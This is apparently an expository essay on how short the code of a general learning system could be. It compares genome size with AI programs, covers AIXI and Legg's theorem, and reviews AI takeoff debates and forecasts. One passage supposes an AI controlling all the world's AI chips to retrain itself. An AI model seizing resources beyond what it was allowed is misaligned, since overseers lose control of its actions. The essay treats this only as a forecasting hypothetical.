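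He then considers whether the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain. People might share perhaps 1 percent of the knowledge they could and still have gained most of the benefit. For example, a thousand individuals who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but even perfect sharing might not let a thousand outdo a hundred million who share a little. However, he notes that the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing.

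Generality might be another one-time gain. In the science fiction novel *Schild's Ladder*, Greg Egan imagines that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no mind can be more general. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument about sharing knowledge. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With enough paper and time, such a person could in principle simulate a great mathematician by hand and still understand none of the mathematics.

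He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed thresholds of both kinds, but he doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed all the important ones. This answers people who expect no further gains beyond the human level, but it doesn't settle how much of the existing gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from a better algorithm. If a small change allowed our ancestors to start accumulating knowledge, the 2 megabytes would include that change, but most of what now separates people from chimpanzees would have built up outside the genome.

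## How long is the code of a general learning system?

The argument from genome size leads to the guess that AI may need only a short program. Programmers have since written systems that learn to converse, write software and prove theorems. Some of that code is public, so we can compare its length with the genome's.

The comparison depends on what counts as the code. Making a language model involves a training program, the software libraries and hardware that run it, a large amount of text, and the weights that training produces. These differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

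### Four sizes for one system

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line Python file that trains a small language model and then generates text with it. The file splits text into units called tokens, defines the network, calculates how each weight affects the error, and adjusts the weights. Rezha Julio notes in *Demystifying AI* that its only imports are three standard Python modules. The file takes up about 10 kilobytes, assuming 50 characters a line.

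The model learns from a list of 32,033 first names, about 230 kilobytes of text. It has 4,192 weights, and after a minute of training on a laptop it produces plausible new names such as "karia" and "vialan". At 32 bits each, the weights take up 17 kilobytes, so even this tiny network is larger than the program that trains it.

A model that can chat needs a longer program. Another of Karpathy's projects, nanochat, has around 8,000 lines of code, mostly in Python, and can train a model to hold a simple conversation with about $100 of rented computing (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* (2025) puts the code at 334 kilobytes. The $100 model has 561 million weights and learns from 11.2 billion tokens.

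Kimi K2 is a large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025. It has about a trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The table's sizes are based on four bytes per token for the two larger models, two bytes per weight for nanochat, and one byte per weight for Kimi K2.

| | microgpt | nanochat ($100 model) | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | 10 KB | 334 KB | unpublished |
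| Training text | 230 KB | 45 GB | 62 TB |
| Learned weights | 17 KB | 1.1 GB | 1 TB |

The libraries and hardware are harder to measure. Nanochat uses PyTorch, which has millions of lines of code including its tests and tools, and runs on Nvidia chips with 80 billion transistors each. Most of this code and hardware is there for speed and for other uses. Microgpt replaces the part of PyTorch that calculates gradients with fewer than 40 lines of Python, and Karpathy describes the two as algorithmically identical. Microgpt still needs the Python interpreter, but the interpreter contains nothing designed for learning.

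One participant in an online discussion argued that comparisons of AI code with the genome should leave out both PyTorch and the weights. The weights come from training, not from programmers. Changing a network from 10 layers to 100 makes it about ten times as large but adds only one digit to the code.

### What corresponds to the genome?

On the simplest reading, the training program corresponds to the genome, the libraries and hardware to the cell and its chemistry, the training text to a lifetime of experience, and the learned weights to an adult's synapses. The part of the genome that describes the brain is between 3 and 83 megabytes, which is 9 to 250 times as long as nanochat's code. The participant in the online discussion guessed, with very low confidence, that the settings needed to turn one general learning algorithm into a whole human cortex might take only a few kilobytes.

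The program and the weights also have the relationship that the genome is supposed to have with the brain. Someone with the training text, the program and the starting random numbers could run the training again and get the same weights, provided that the hardware did its arithmetic in the same order. So

K(weights | text) ≤ length of the program + length of the random seed + c,

where c allows for the machinery underneath. A terabyte of weights can therefore have a very short description for anyone who already has the text.

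But children hear only perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Kimi K2 learned from more than 100,000 times as many tokens. The difference is much smaller if vision counts. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 26 terabytes a year, so one eye would send more than Kimi K2's 62 terabytes of training text before the child turned three. However, most of this visual data is repetitive, and it doesn't include written explanations of subjects like calculus.

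A more serious problem is that training on text may stand in for evolution as well as for learning. A network starts with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has a good deal of structure. Karpathy has called pretraining, the first stage of training, a crude substitute for evolution. A pretrained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This looks more like the quick learning of an animal with a suitable inherited brain than like the slow training that produced the weights.

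On that reading, the weights correspond to the genome, and the comparison reverses. Kimi K2's terabyte is 12,000 times the high estimate for a person's functional DNA. Neither reading is fully right, because the weights hold both general ways of learning and huge numbers of facts that no genome contains. Nobody knows how to divide the terabyte between the two.

The short program and the genome also aren't equivalent, because the genome builds a learner that acquires language from a child's experience, whereas nanochat's 334 kilobytes build one that needs billions of words to hold a shaky conversation. Some of the genome's extra megabytes may explain why a child needs so much less text. A program that could learn from a child's experience might be much longer than nanochat, or it might depend on a short idea that nobody has had yet.

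### A general agent in one line

In theory, the definition of a general agent can be far shorter than any of these programs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced one called AIXI in 2000. It acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and its life ends after cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action on one line, which in simplified notation is

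aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum runs over programs q that might be generating the agent's environment, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

1. Take every program that would have produced exactly what the agent has observed so far, given its actions.
2. Give each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so that a program three bits longer counts for an eighth as much.
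3. Use these weights to average the total future reward of each possible plan. The alternating sums and maximums allow the agent to adjust its plan to what it sees along the way.
4. Take the first action of the best plan.

AIXI begins with no knowledge of the world except this preference for short programs. Hutter notes that a robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first, or its battery would run out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher average reward over all computable environments when simpler ones count for more, though other agents can beat it in particular environments.

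No computer can run AIXI. Its first step involves infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce the required output. In 2012 Hutter wrote that AIXI was at least "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could print successive guesses at the right action that would eventually stop changing, though nobody would know when they had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) corrected this by showing that the standard version isn't limit-computable, although a version that accepts slightly less than the best reward and calculates future value differently is. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an account of the theory, calls incomputability the model's major drawback.

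One approximation of AIXI learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, write that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to keep improving steadily. They see pretraining on internet text as a rough but practical version of AIXI's predictor, since both reward compact explanations of data. They call this argument incomplete and doubt that the theory has been a main driver of modern AI.

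#### Why running time doesn't count

AIXI can have a short definition because description length doesn't include running time. Similarly, a busy beaver's rules take only a few bytes, even though it runs for a very long time. "Try every program of up to 334 kilobytes and keep the one that learns best" is also a short instruction, but there are about 10^800,000 such programs.

In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for time as well:

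Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of the number of steps),

taken over all programs that output x. It rules out absurd searches, because a program that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps pays a penalty of 1,000 bits. However, it barely registers the costs that developers actually face. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so its pretraining took

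6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The logarithm of that number is 81, so months of computing on a large cluster add about as much to Levin's measure as ten letters of code. A developer therefore has to plan for code and computing separately.

### Legg's limit on short predictors

AIXI can't run, but perhaps a short program that can run would be nearly as general. Shane Legg studied this possibility in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit, with no limit on time or memory. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

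Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. The proof turns the predictor against itself:

1. Take any predictor p.
2. Build a sequence by asking p for its prediction at each position and writing down the opposite digit. By construction, p gets every digit wrong.
3. A program for this sequence needs only p and a short instruction to flip its answers, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c.
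4. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n.
5. Therefore K(p) + c > n, and p can't be much simpler than n.

If p predicts 0 at the start and then always predicts a repeat of the last digit, the opposite sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This sequence is very simple, yet p gets every digit wrong. A predictor that also recognised alternation would fail on some other sequence, only slightly more complicated than the new predictor. Adding randomness to the predictions doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

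The limit is nearly exact, because Legg also described a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence up to complexity n. It runs all programs of up to n bits and predicts the next digit from one whose output matches the digits so far. Some programs never produce enough output, and the predictor would wait for them forever, so it stores the number of programs that keep producing output, which takes up most of its length.

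This result is much weaker than a proof that general intelligence needs long code, because a short predictor can still learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random digits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be correct on every digit after the first million.

Legg showed that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits seen. Sequences that require long predictors therefore take an astronomical time to compute. If the regularities in the world are quicker to compute than that, the theorem does not imply that a program that learns them must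 be long.

That short predictor is as impractical as AIXI. To predict the next digit after seeing 50, it has to run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, which would take about 160,000 years on a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second. If predictors also have a time limit, the flipping argument still applies, because flipping a digit takes almost no extra time. Any fast, short predictor therefore fails on some sequence generated by a program that is nearly as fast and short. In encryption, for example, a small program with a secret key can produce digits that no practical learner can predict.

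Legg's result rules out a short, runnable program that can learn to predict every sequence, but it puts no lower limit on the length of the code for human-level ability. The theorem applies to brains as well as programs, so people can't predict every sequence either, and an AI could match them without being able to do so.

Above a complexity of perhaps a thousand bits, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even if it does. He therefore expected the development of very general predictors to become mostly experimental.

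### Searching for learning algorithms

If short learning algorithms exist, a computer might find them by search. Researchers fixed the form of the evolved rules for simulated robots in advance, but *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) let almost the whole algorithm evolve.

Each candidate was a program with three parts, which set the starting values, made predictions, and learned from the correct answers. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations at the level of high-school mathematics, with no ready-made gradients or network layers. The search started from empty programs. It repeatedly chose some programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

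In one experiment, an evolutionary search looked for programs that could learn tasks whose correct answers came from small networks with random weights. When the search used a single task, the resulting program contained that network's weights. When it used many tasks, each with different weights, the search produced backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients. The complete algorithm has 14 instructions. The code contained only what was constant across tasks and left the rest to be learned, much as a genome can encode how to find the point around which the night sky turns but not where food will be. The researchers had made this search easier by allowing only the operations that such networks need.

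A broader search used pairs of categories from the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best evolved algorithm distinguished the two categories with 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for an ordinary two-layer network and 77.7 percent for a simpler linear method. It had evolved several techniques that people already used, such as adding noise to the input.

Finding these short programs took an enormous search. Only about one random program in ten million was good enough even at fitting a straight-line relationship. The CIFAR-10 search used 10,000 processors. If each tested 2,000 programs per second, together they would cover nearly nine trillion programs in five days. The programs had no loops, so the evolutionary search would have had to discover each additional layer of a network separately.

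#### A learning rule that is itself a network

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas in learning from rewards, such as temporal-difference learning. A larger project, *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), produced a rule that outperforms many designed by people.

Each agent in DiscoRL chooses actions and also makes extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent should change. The meta-network starts out random, so its learning rule is useless at first. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn by this same rule, and the researchers calculate how to adjust the meta-network so that the agents do better. Over time, some of the extra predictions came to anticipate events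 such as large rewards.

Training on 57 Atari games produced a rule called Disco57, which also worked in games outside that set. Adding more varied environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may take over the design of such algorithms.

This success doesn't show that good learning rules are short. The temporal-difference equation fits on one line, but DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, and its description must include the network's learned numbers. Finding the rule also took a lot of play, which *GREMLIN* (2026) puts at roughly 34.2 billion steps for Disco57. GREMLIN trains its own rule on automatically generated games in 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer, but its agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images. It is also unclear how far such rules generalise. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*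 (2026) points out that they come from environments with a single learner, and tests Disco103 with a teammate that is also learning.

#### Language models as inventors

Recent searches use language models to rewrite code, which keeps the results readable. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) excludes the standard mechanisms to force the search towards unusual ones. After tuning, the algorithms it found were competitive on several common test tasks.

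In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from three standard algorithms and had a language model rewrite five components of each, first one at a time and then together. They eliminated most candidates after short training runs and did full runs only for the few that remained. Performance improved on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40, 84 and 32 percent for the three algorithms.

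Much of this gain came from weak starting points. When Li and colleagues started one algorithm from better public code, the median gain over nine tasks was only 2.6 percent. On a simulated running task, evolution raised their own version's score from 302 to 647, but the public code scored 713 before any evolution. The searches repeatedly found some of the same improvements, such as an error measure less sensitive to extreme values, which appeared in 21 of the 22 best programs for two of the algorithms. These are useful refinements of known methods rather than new principles of learning, and the search that found them relied on a language model whose weights already contain much human knowledge about algorithms.

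### Short ideas, small improvements or more computing?

If the code of a general learner is short, a few ideas might account for most of the progress in AI. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues give a rate of about threefold a year over the past decade. Over the same period, hardware improved about 1.5-fold a year for the same money, and spending on it grew about 2.5-fold. Together these make

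3 × 1.5 × 2.5 ≈ 11 times as much effective computing each year.

Because the factors behind this growth multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for 45 percent, spending for 38 percent and better hardware for 17 percent. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that recent algorithms have improved faster, at about sixfold a year, which would raise their share to 58 percent. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also thought computing might still be the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if finding a good algorithm takes many experiments.

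In these estimates, "algorithms" mostly means whatever remains after accounting for computing, so cleaner or better-chosen training data can count as a better algorithm even if the learning code doesn't change.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to many small changes that add up. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that most helped only modestly. Most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing.

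The whole transformer takes fewer than 40 lines in microgpt, so one short idea probably mattered more than a long list of refinements, but only because developers had far more computing power and text to use it with. On a small computer in 2012, the transformer might have looked like another modest improvement.

### Nielsen's thousand lines

In the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015), Michael Nielsen predicted that nobody would ever find a really short program for AI, meaning one of up to about a thousand lines of Python. He counted a computer as intelligent only if it could think at least as well as a human. He expected AI to need many more powerful ideas, and quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who had said that some of the developments then under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen still thought researchers should act as though a short program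 existed, because optimists try more things.

The systems of 2026 can do much of what he had in mind. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also list things the systems do poorly, such as learning continually and planning reliably. Karpathy writes that microgpt's 200 lines contain the full algorithm behind such models and that everything else only improves efficiency.

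Microgpt is too slow to train a large model. It performs about 180 million operations on its weights in its minute of training, or 3 million per second. At that speed, Kimi K2's pretraining would take around 30 billion years. Besides speed, Karpathy's list of what large models add includes training after pretraining, first on selected conversations and then on tasks where a person, another model or a program scores the answers. Someone has to supply those tasks and scores, and they could take far more space than the learning algorithm, just as inherited rewards and reflexes may take more space in the genome than the brain's learning rules.

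Nielsen's prediction therefore holds for a program that has to work by itself. No thousand-line program has produced anything like a leading model of 2026 without existing libraries, a vast amount of human writing and a long list of scored tasks. If the program may use these, he was probably too pessimistic, because the part that does the learning already fits in a fifth of his limit.

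## What do AI forecasters conclude from the argument?

Forecasters have used the small size of the genome to argue about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive, how much computing it will need and how hard it will be to discover. The genome's size alone isn't enough to answer any of these questions. Each argument adds a premise about how people or evolution find good designs, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

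### Ten insights or thousands

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, on a blog. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself that much within weeks or even hours, leaving everyone else far behind. He called this "foom". Hanson also expected AI to speed up economic growth a great deal, but he thought many firms and machines would share the gains. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and includes a transcript of their 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm.

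At Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued from the genome:

1. At least 90 percent of the genome's 750 megabytes is junk, and the rest has to build the whole body.
2. The brain's design is therefore simple compared with Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system.
3. So it probably doesn't depend on a thousand separate deep insights into intelligence.
4. If only a few insights are missing, one small team could find them first and get far ahead.

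He guessed that about ten insights were missing. He got that number by comparing what researchers already understood with what an encyclopedia of cognitive science listed as unexplained, and he admitted that this part was intuitive.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because a genome too small to list the brain's connections could still hold a thousand insights. Yudkowsky's own estimate for the brain's wiring is 7.5 megabytes, enough for 750 programs as long as microgpt, which contains a complete learning algorithm.

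Hanson replied that a mind's power is "largely about content", meaning the facts, routines and strategies it holds. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better roads and pipes, but few people would move there, because a city's strength comes mostly from the many people doing specific things there.

Hanson had made a similar point in 2008 with the story of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. The team planned to use each new tool to build better ones, much as Yudkowsky expected an AI to do, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

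Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have skills people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but no amount of such content makes them better at any science. He thought a small change in architecture had let humans produce in hours the kind of content that took evolution millions of years. Hanson accepted that something like this had happened once, probably when our ancestors became able to pass on culture. He doubted that many more steps of that kind remained to be found, and we can't tell from the size of the genome whether he was right.

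Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree that a takeoff would be sudden if an AI design had to be right before it was useful. Hanson's example was a computer copy of a scanned brain, which is useless when almost right and fully capable once right. Yudkowsky compared this to a phone number, where dialling 90 percent of it correctly doesn't get you 90 percent of the person. A short design could have such a threshold, but a short design can also be useful long before it is finished.

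#### Objections from neuroscience

Hallquist (2012), in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, argued that the brain may not be as simple as Yudkowsky suggested in his remarks at Jane Street. Damage to particular brain areas causes similar and very specific losses in different people. For example, damage to one area can leave a person able to understand speech but hardly able to produce it. Hallquist inferred that many areas have their own specialised and probably complicated wiring.

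He also argued that a compact design need not contain deep insights. Programmers told to shrink Windows might find clever ways to reuse code, but these wouldn't help them write a more powerful operating system. A commenter disagreed, citing a real project that aimed to do the work of Windows and its main applications in 20,000 lines of code. The commenter said that reusing code had made that system more flexible.

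Part of this criticism rests on a transcription error. In Hallquist's transcript, Yudkowsky says that the brain probably involves 1,000 deep insights. In the published version, he says "we can't say" that.

Hallquist's last objection was that the brain also gets information from its environment. One commenter on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* replied that a newborn has received little of it and can already learn. The objection therefore matters for copying an adult brain, but much less for writing a program that learns.

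#### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became better than any person. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, since centuries of human knowledge about Go had proved unnecessary.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data. Programmers have many such tools and still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. He expected any system with abilities as broad as a person's to need such combinations too, so he learned little from the discovery of one more tool.

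Go is also an unusually easy case for learning without human content. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) points out that a tiny program can simulate everything that happens in Go, and that the system played far more games than any human expert could. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate's predictions, DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II had to start from human games.

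### What evolution was selecting for

Another version of the takeoff argument starts from the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. If a few changes to an ape produced a species that dominates the planet, a few changes to an AI might have an equally sudden effect. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in 2018.

He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. When selection began to favour such abilities, progress was fast because the easy improvements were still available. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should adopt each easy improvement soon after it becomes possible. That would make progress smoother.

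Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) split the reply into two claims. He was 50 percent confident that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only 30 percent confident that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs.

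He doubts the first claim partly because of how copying errors accumulate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for about 1/(1 − p) rounds of copying. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles this from 10 rounds to 20. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

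On the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers also miss good ideas. Many of them dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. An idea found late can cause a bigger jump, because developers can immediately use it with far more computing power than they had earlier.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that having most of the ideas doesn't guarantee a proportionate share of the results. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane weren't just aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of a human brain, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

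These examples show that sudden jumps happen, but they don't establish that AI will have one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano asks why general intelligence should depend on a "secret sauce". If he is right about selection, we can infer little about how suddenly AI will improve from the genetic difference, even if it is as small as the byte counts suggest.

### A compact algorithm nobody has found

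In a 2025 series on AI takeoff, Steven Byrnes argued that the human cortex proves that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists. He thinks language models work differently and that nobody has discovered this algorithm yet.

Byrnes expects the algorithm to need little computing power, so a small team could develop it. He also expects it to arrive suddenly. Language models were useful early because they imitate what people write. An algorithm that learns without imitating people might do nothing impressive until it works properly. Byrnes thinks making it superhuman would be only slightly harder than making it useful at all.

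He considers the size of the genome a weaker argument than people's ability to learn rocket engineering, and he thinks the uniformity of the cortex is a stronger argument than either. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the whole brain before superintelligent AI exists. AI developers can ignore the parts that handle reflexes such as vomiting, so the part of the inherited design they need could be much smaller than the brain's share of the genome.

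This caveat supports his argument about the learning algorithm more than his argument about the rewards that direct it. A developer can leave out vomiting but has to supply some goals, and nobody knows how simple a sufficient set of goals could be.

One critic was surprised that Byrnes thought the brain's algorithm was so simple that people must discover it soon and nearly all at once. Byrnes replied that he thought this would probably happen within 25 years but wasn't overwhelmingly confident.

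Cannell agrees that the brain's learning algorithm is compact, but he thinks today's neural networks already use the brain's main trick, whereas Byrnes thinks they lack it. Cannell argues that evolution has explored designs for neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in distantly related animals, and that AI researchers have since arrived at much the same solutions. He reasons that a radically better design that both searches missed would have to be very hard to find.

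Cannell also calculated how fast an AI could retrain itself. He estimated that training a system of human ability takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. The world then had fewer than a million top-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. Even an AI that controlled all of them would need between 15 minutes and a day to retrain itself, and longer as it grew. This limit would matter much less if Byrnes is right that a better algorithm needs far less computing.

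### The genome anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computing the training would take from several biological quantities, or "anchors", one of which was the genome.

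The genome anchor treats evolution as a training process that adjusts the genome. It makes two assumptions:

- The AI has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or 750 million.
- Each training episode lasts about a human generation, because evolution "finds out" how good a genome is only after its owner has lived and had children.

The AI still does roughly as much computing per second as a brain. A simplified calculation uses one episode per parameter, a billion seconds (32 years) per episode and 10¹⁵ operations per second:

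7.5 × 10⁸ episodes × 10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 10³³ operations.

Cotra used a more detailed rule for the number of episodes and a range for each quantity, but her central estimate was also roughly 10³³. She gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent and the anchors based on brain size a combined 65 percent. She divided the rest among a human lifetime of learning, the whole of evolution, and the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough.

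A small genome doesn't make training cheap in this calculation, because the long episodes more than cancel the saving from having few parameters.

The genome anchor's main weakness is that a byte of DNA and a parameter have different functions. A parameter usually sets the strength of one connection, while a gene can affect billions of connections by changing how the brain grows. The anchor also counts every byte of the genome, including junk DNA. Finally, developers don't have to wait a generation for feedback, as evolution does. Kimi K2 has about 1,300 times as many weights as the genome has bytes, but it could learn something from each of its 15.5 trillion training tokens.

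#### How the forecast looks now

Cotra's overall forecast centred on about 2050. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, writes that this date "no longer seems plausible", although he credits the report with predicting that larger models would drive an AI boom. According to a passage from his article quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra was close on developers' spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year and they improved by 200 percent.

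Over six years, efficiency gains of 30 percent a year cut the computing needed for a task by a factor of about 5, and gains of 200 percent a year cut it by a factor of 729. Even the larger reduction is too small to make the genome anchor credible. It lowers the anchor's estimate from 10³³ operations to about 1.4 × 10³⁰, which is still more than 400,000 times the computing used to pretrain Kimi K2.

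*Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating how much computation AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. If systems like those of 2026 become transformative with only modest further growth, the genome anchor was too high by a factor of many thousands. Someone who thinks these systems still lack something essential could say that the anchor hasn't been tested yet.

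### Short programs can be hard to find

The computer scientist Eric Baum accepted that the mind is a compact program but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), he argued that the program works because it is compact, since a short program that fits a great deal of experience has probably captured real structure in the world. But finding such a program is usually a very hard computational problem. Evolution solved it by testing enormous numbers of creatures, so the shortness of the genome does not mean that the program was easy to find.

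Suppose a useful program is exactly 100 bits long, or about 13 typed characters. The number of programs someone may have to test to find it depends on whether an incomplete program is any use.

| What counts as progress | Programs to test, at most |
|---|---|
| only the complete program | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| each of ten 10-bit parts | 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 |
| each single bit | 100 × 2 = 200 |

A computer that tested 10¹⁸ programs per second would need up to 40,000 years for the first search and a tiny fraction of a second for the others. All three searches find a program of the same length, so the length is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to find the program.

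Testing a learning program also takes far longer than testing a 13-character program, because the tester has to let it learn. If each test ran for a human lifetime of learning, at 10²⁴ operations, even the 10,240 tests in the second row would take about 10²⁸ operations. Cotra's highest anchor is an estimate of the computing done by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations.

The best reply to Baum is that people don't search as evolution does. They can reason about why a design failed, test ideas on small problems and copy ideas from brains. They can also use gradients, which show how to improve every parameter at once. And much of evolution's search was for immune systems, digestion and everything else that keeps animals alive. The total amount of search is therefore a poor estimate of how much developers need, though it shows that a short answer can take a very long search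 to find.

The table also shows a tension in the arguments for a sudden takeoff, because an algorithm that does nothing until every part is in place would arrive suddenly but would also be the hardest to find. If its parts were useful separately, it would be easier to find, but people would probably notice the progress before it was complete. For Byrnes's scenario to happen, researchers would need some sign that they are getting closer other than useful parts, such as a better theory of how the cortex learns.

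### What has happened since

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate produced the most predictions that people can now check. The table follows the scoring in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | no | yes | language models far surpassed it |
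| Does progress need vast computing? | no; a 2008 desktop might be enough | yes | training runs grew enormously |
| Will AI projects share methods? | rarely | increasingly | most now use transformers |
| Does AI need human content? | mostly not | yes | not for Go, but language models learn from it |
| How many insights are missing? | about ten, or fewer | very many | disputed |

The scoring puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. One commenter scored them differently, crediting Yudkowsky with predicting very general architectures and shorter timelines, and Hanson with predicting the importance of computing and large investments. Hanson's timelines have done badly. In 2017 he estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

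Language models don't fully support either Yudkowsky or Hanson on architecture and content. Their architecture is general and has a short description, as Yudkowsky expected, but it achieves little without trillions of words of human writing, which may be more content than even Hanson imagined. They absorbed that content through one learning algorithm, whereas Cyc's builders entered facts by hand.

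More recent evidence on the number of insights is also mixed, because researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress came from the transformer and how much from many small changes. Jared Kaplan said in December 2026 that algorithms have driven most recent gains, which supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms over computing. But those gains came from large companies with huge budgets, not from a team in a basement.

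Christiano's view fits the years up to 2026 fairly well. AI became commercially useful in stages, several companies stayed close to the lead, and no single discovery gave one of them a lead the others couldn't close. His test based on world economic output hasn't yet distinguished his view from Yudkowsky's, because output hasn't doubled within four years and Yudkowsky also expected growth to look normal until very late.

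Byrnes's claim is about a different algorithm, so progress in language models doesn't refute it. No such algorithm had appeared publicly by December 2026. But language models can now write large programs and prove new theorems, which makes it more likely that they will reach superhuman ability first, or that researchers will use them to find that algorithm. Language models still learn poorly from continuing experience, which the cortex does well, so a brain-like algorithm could still improve on them.

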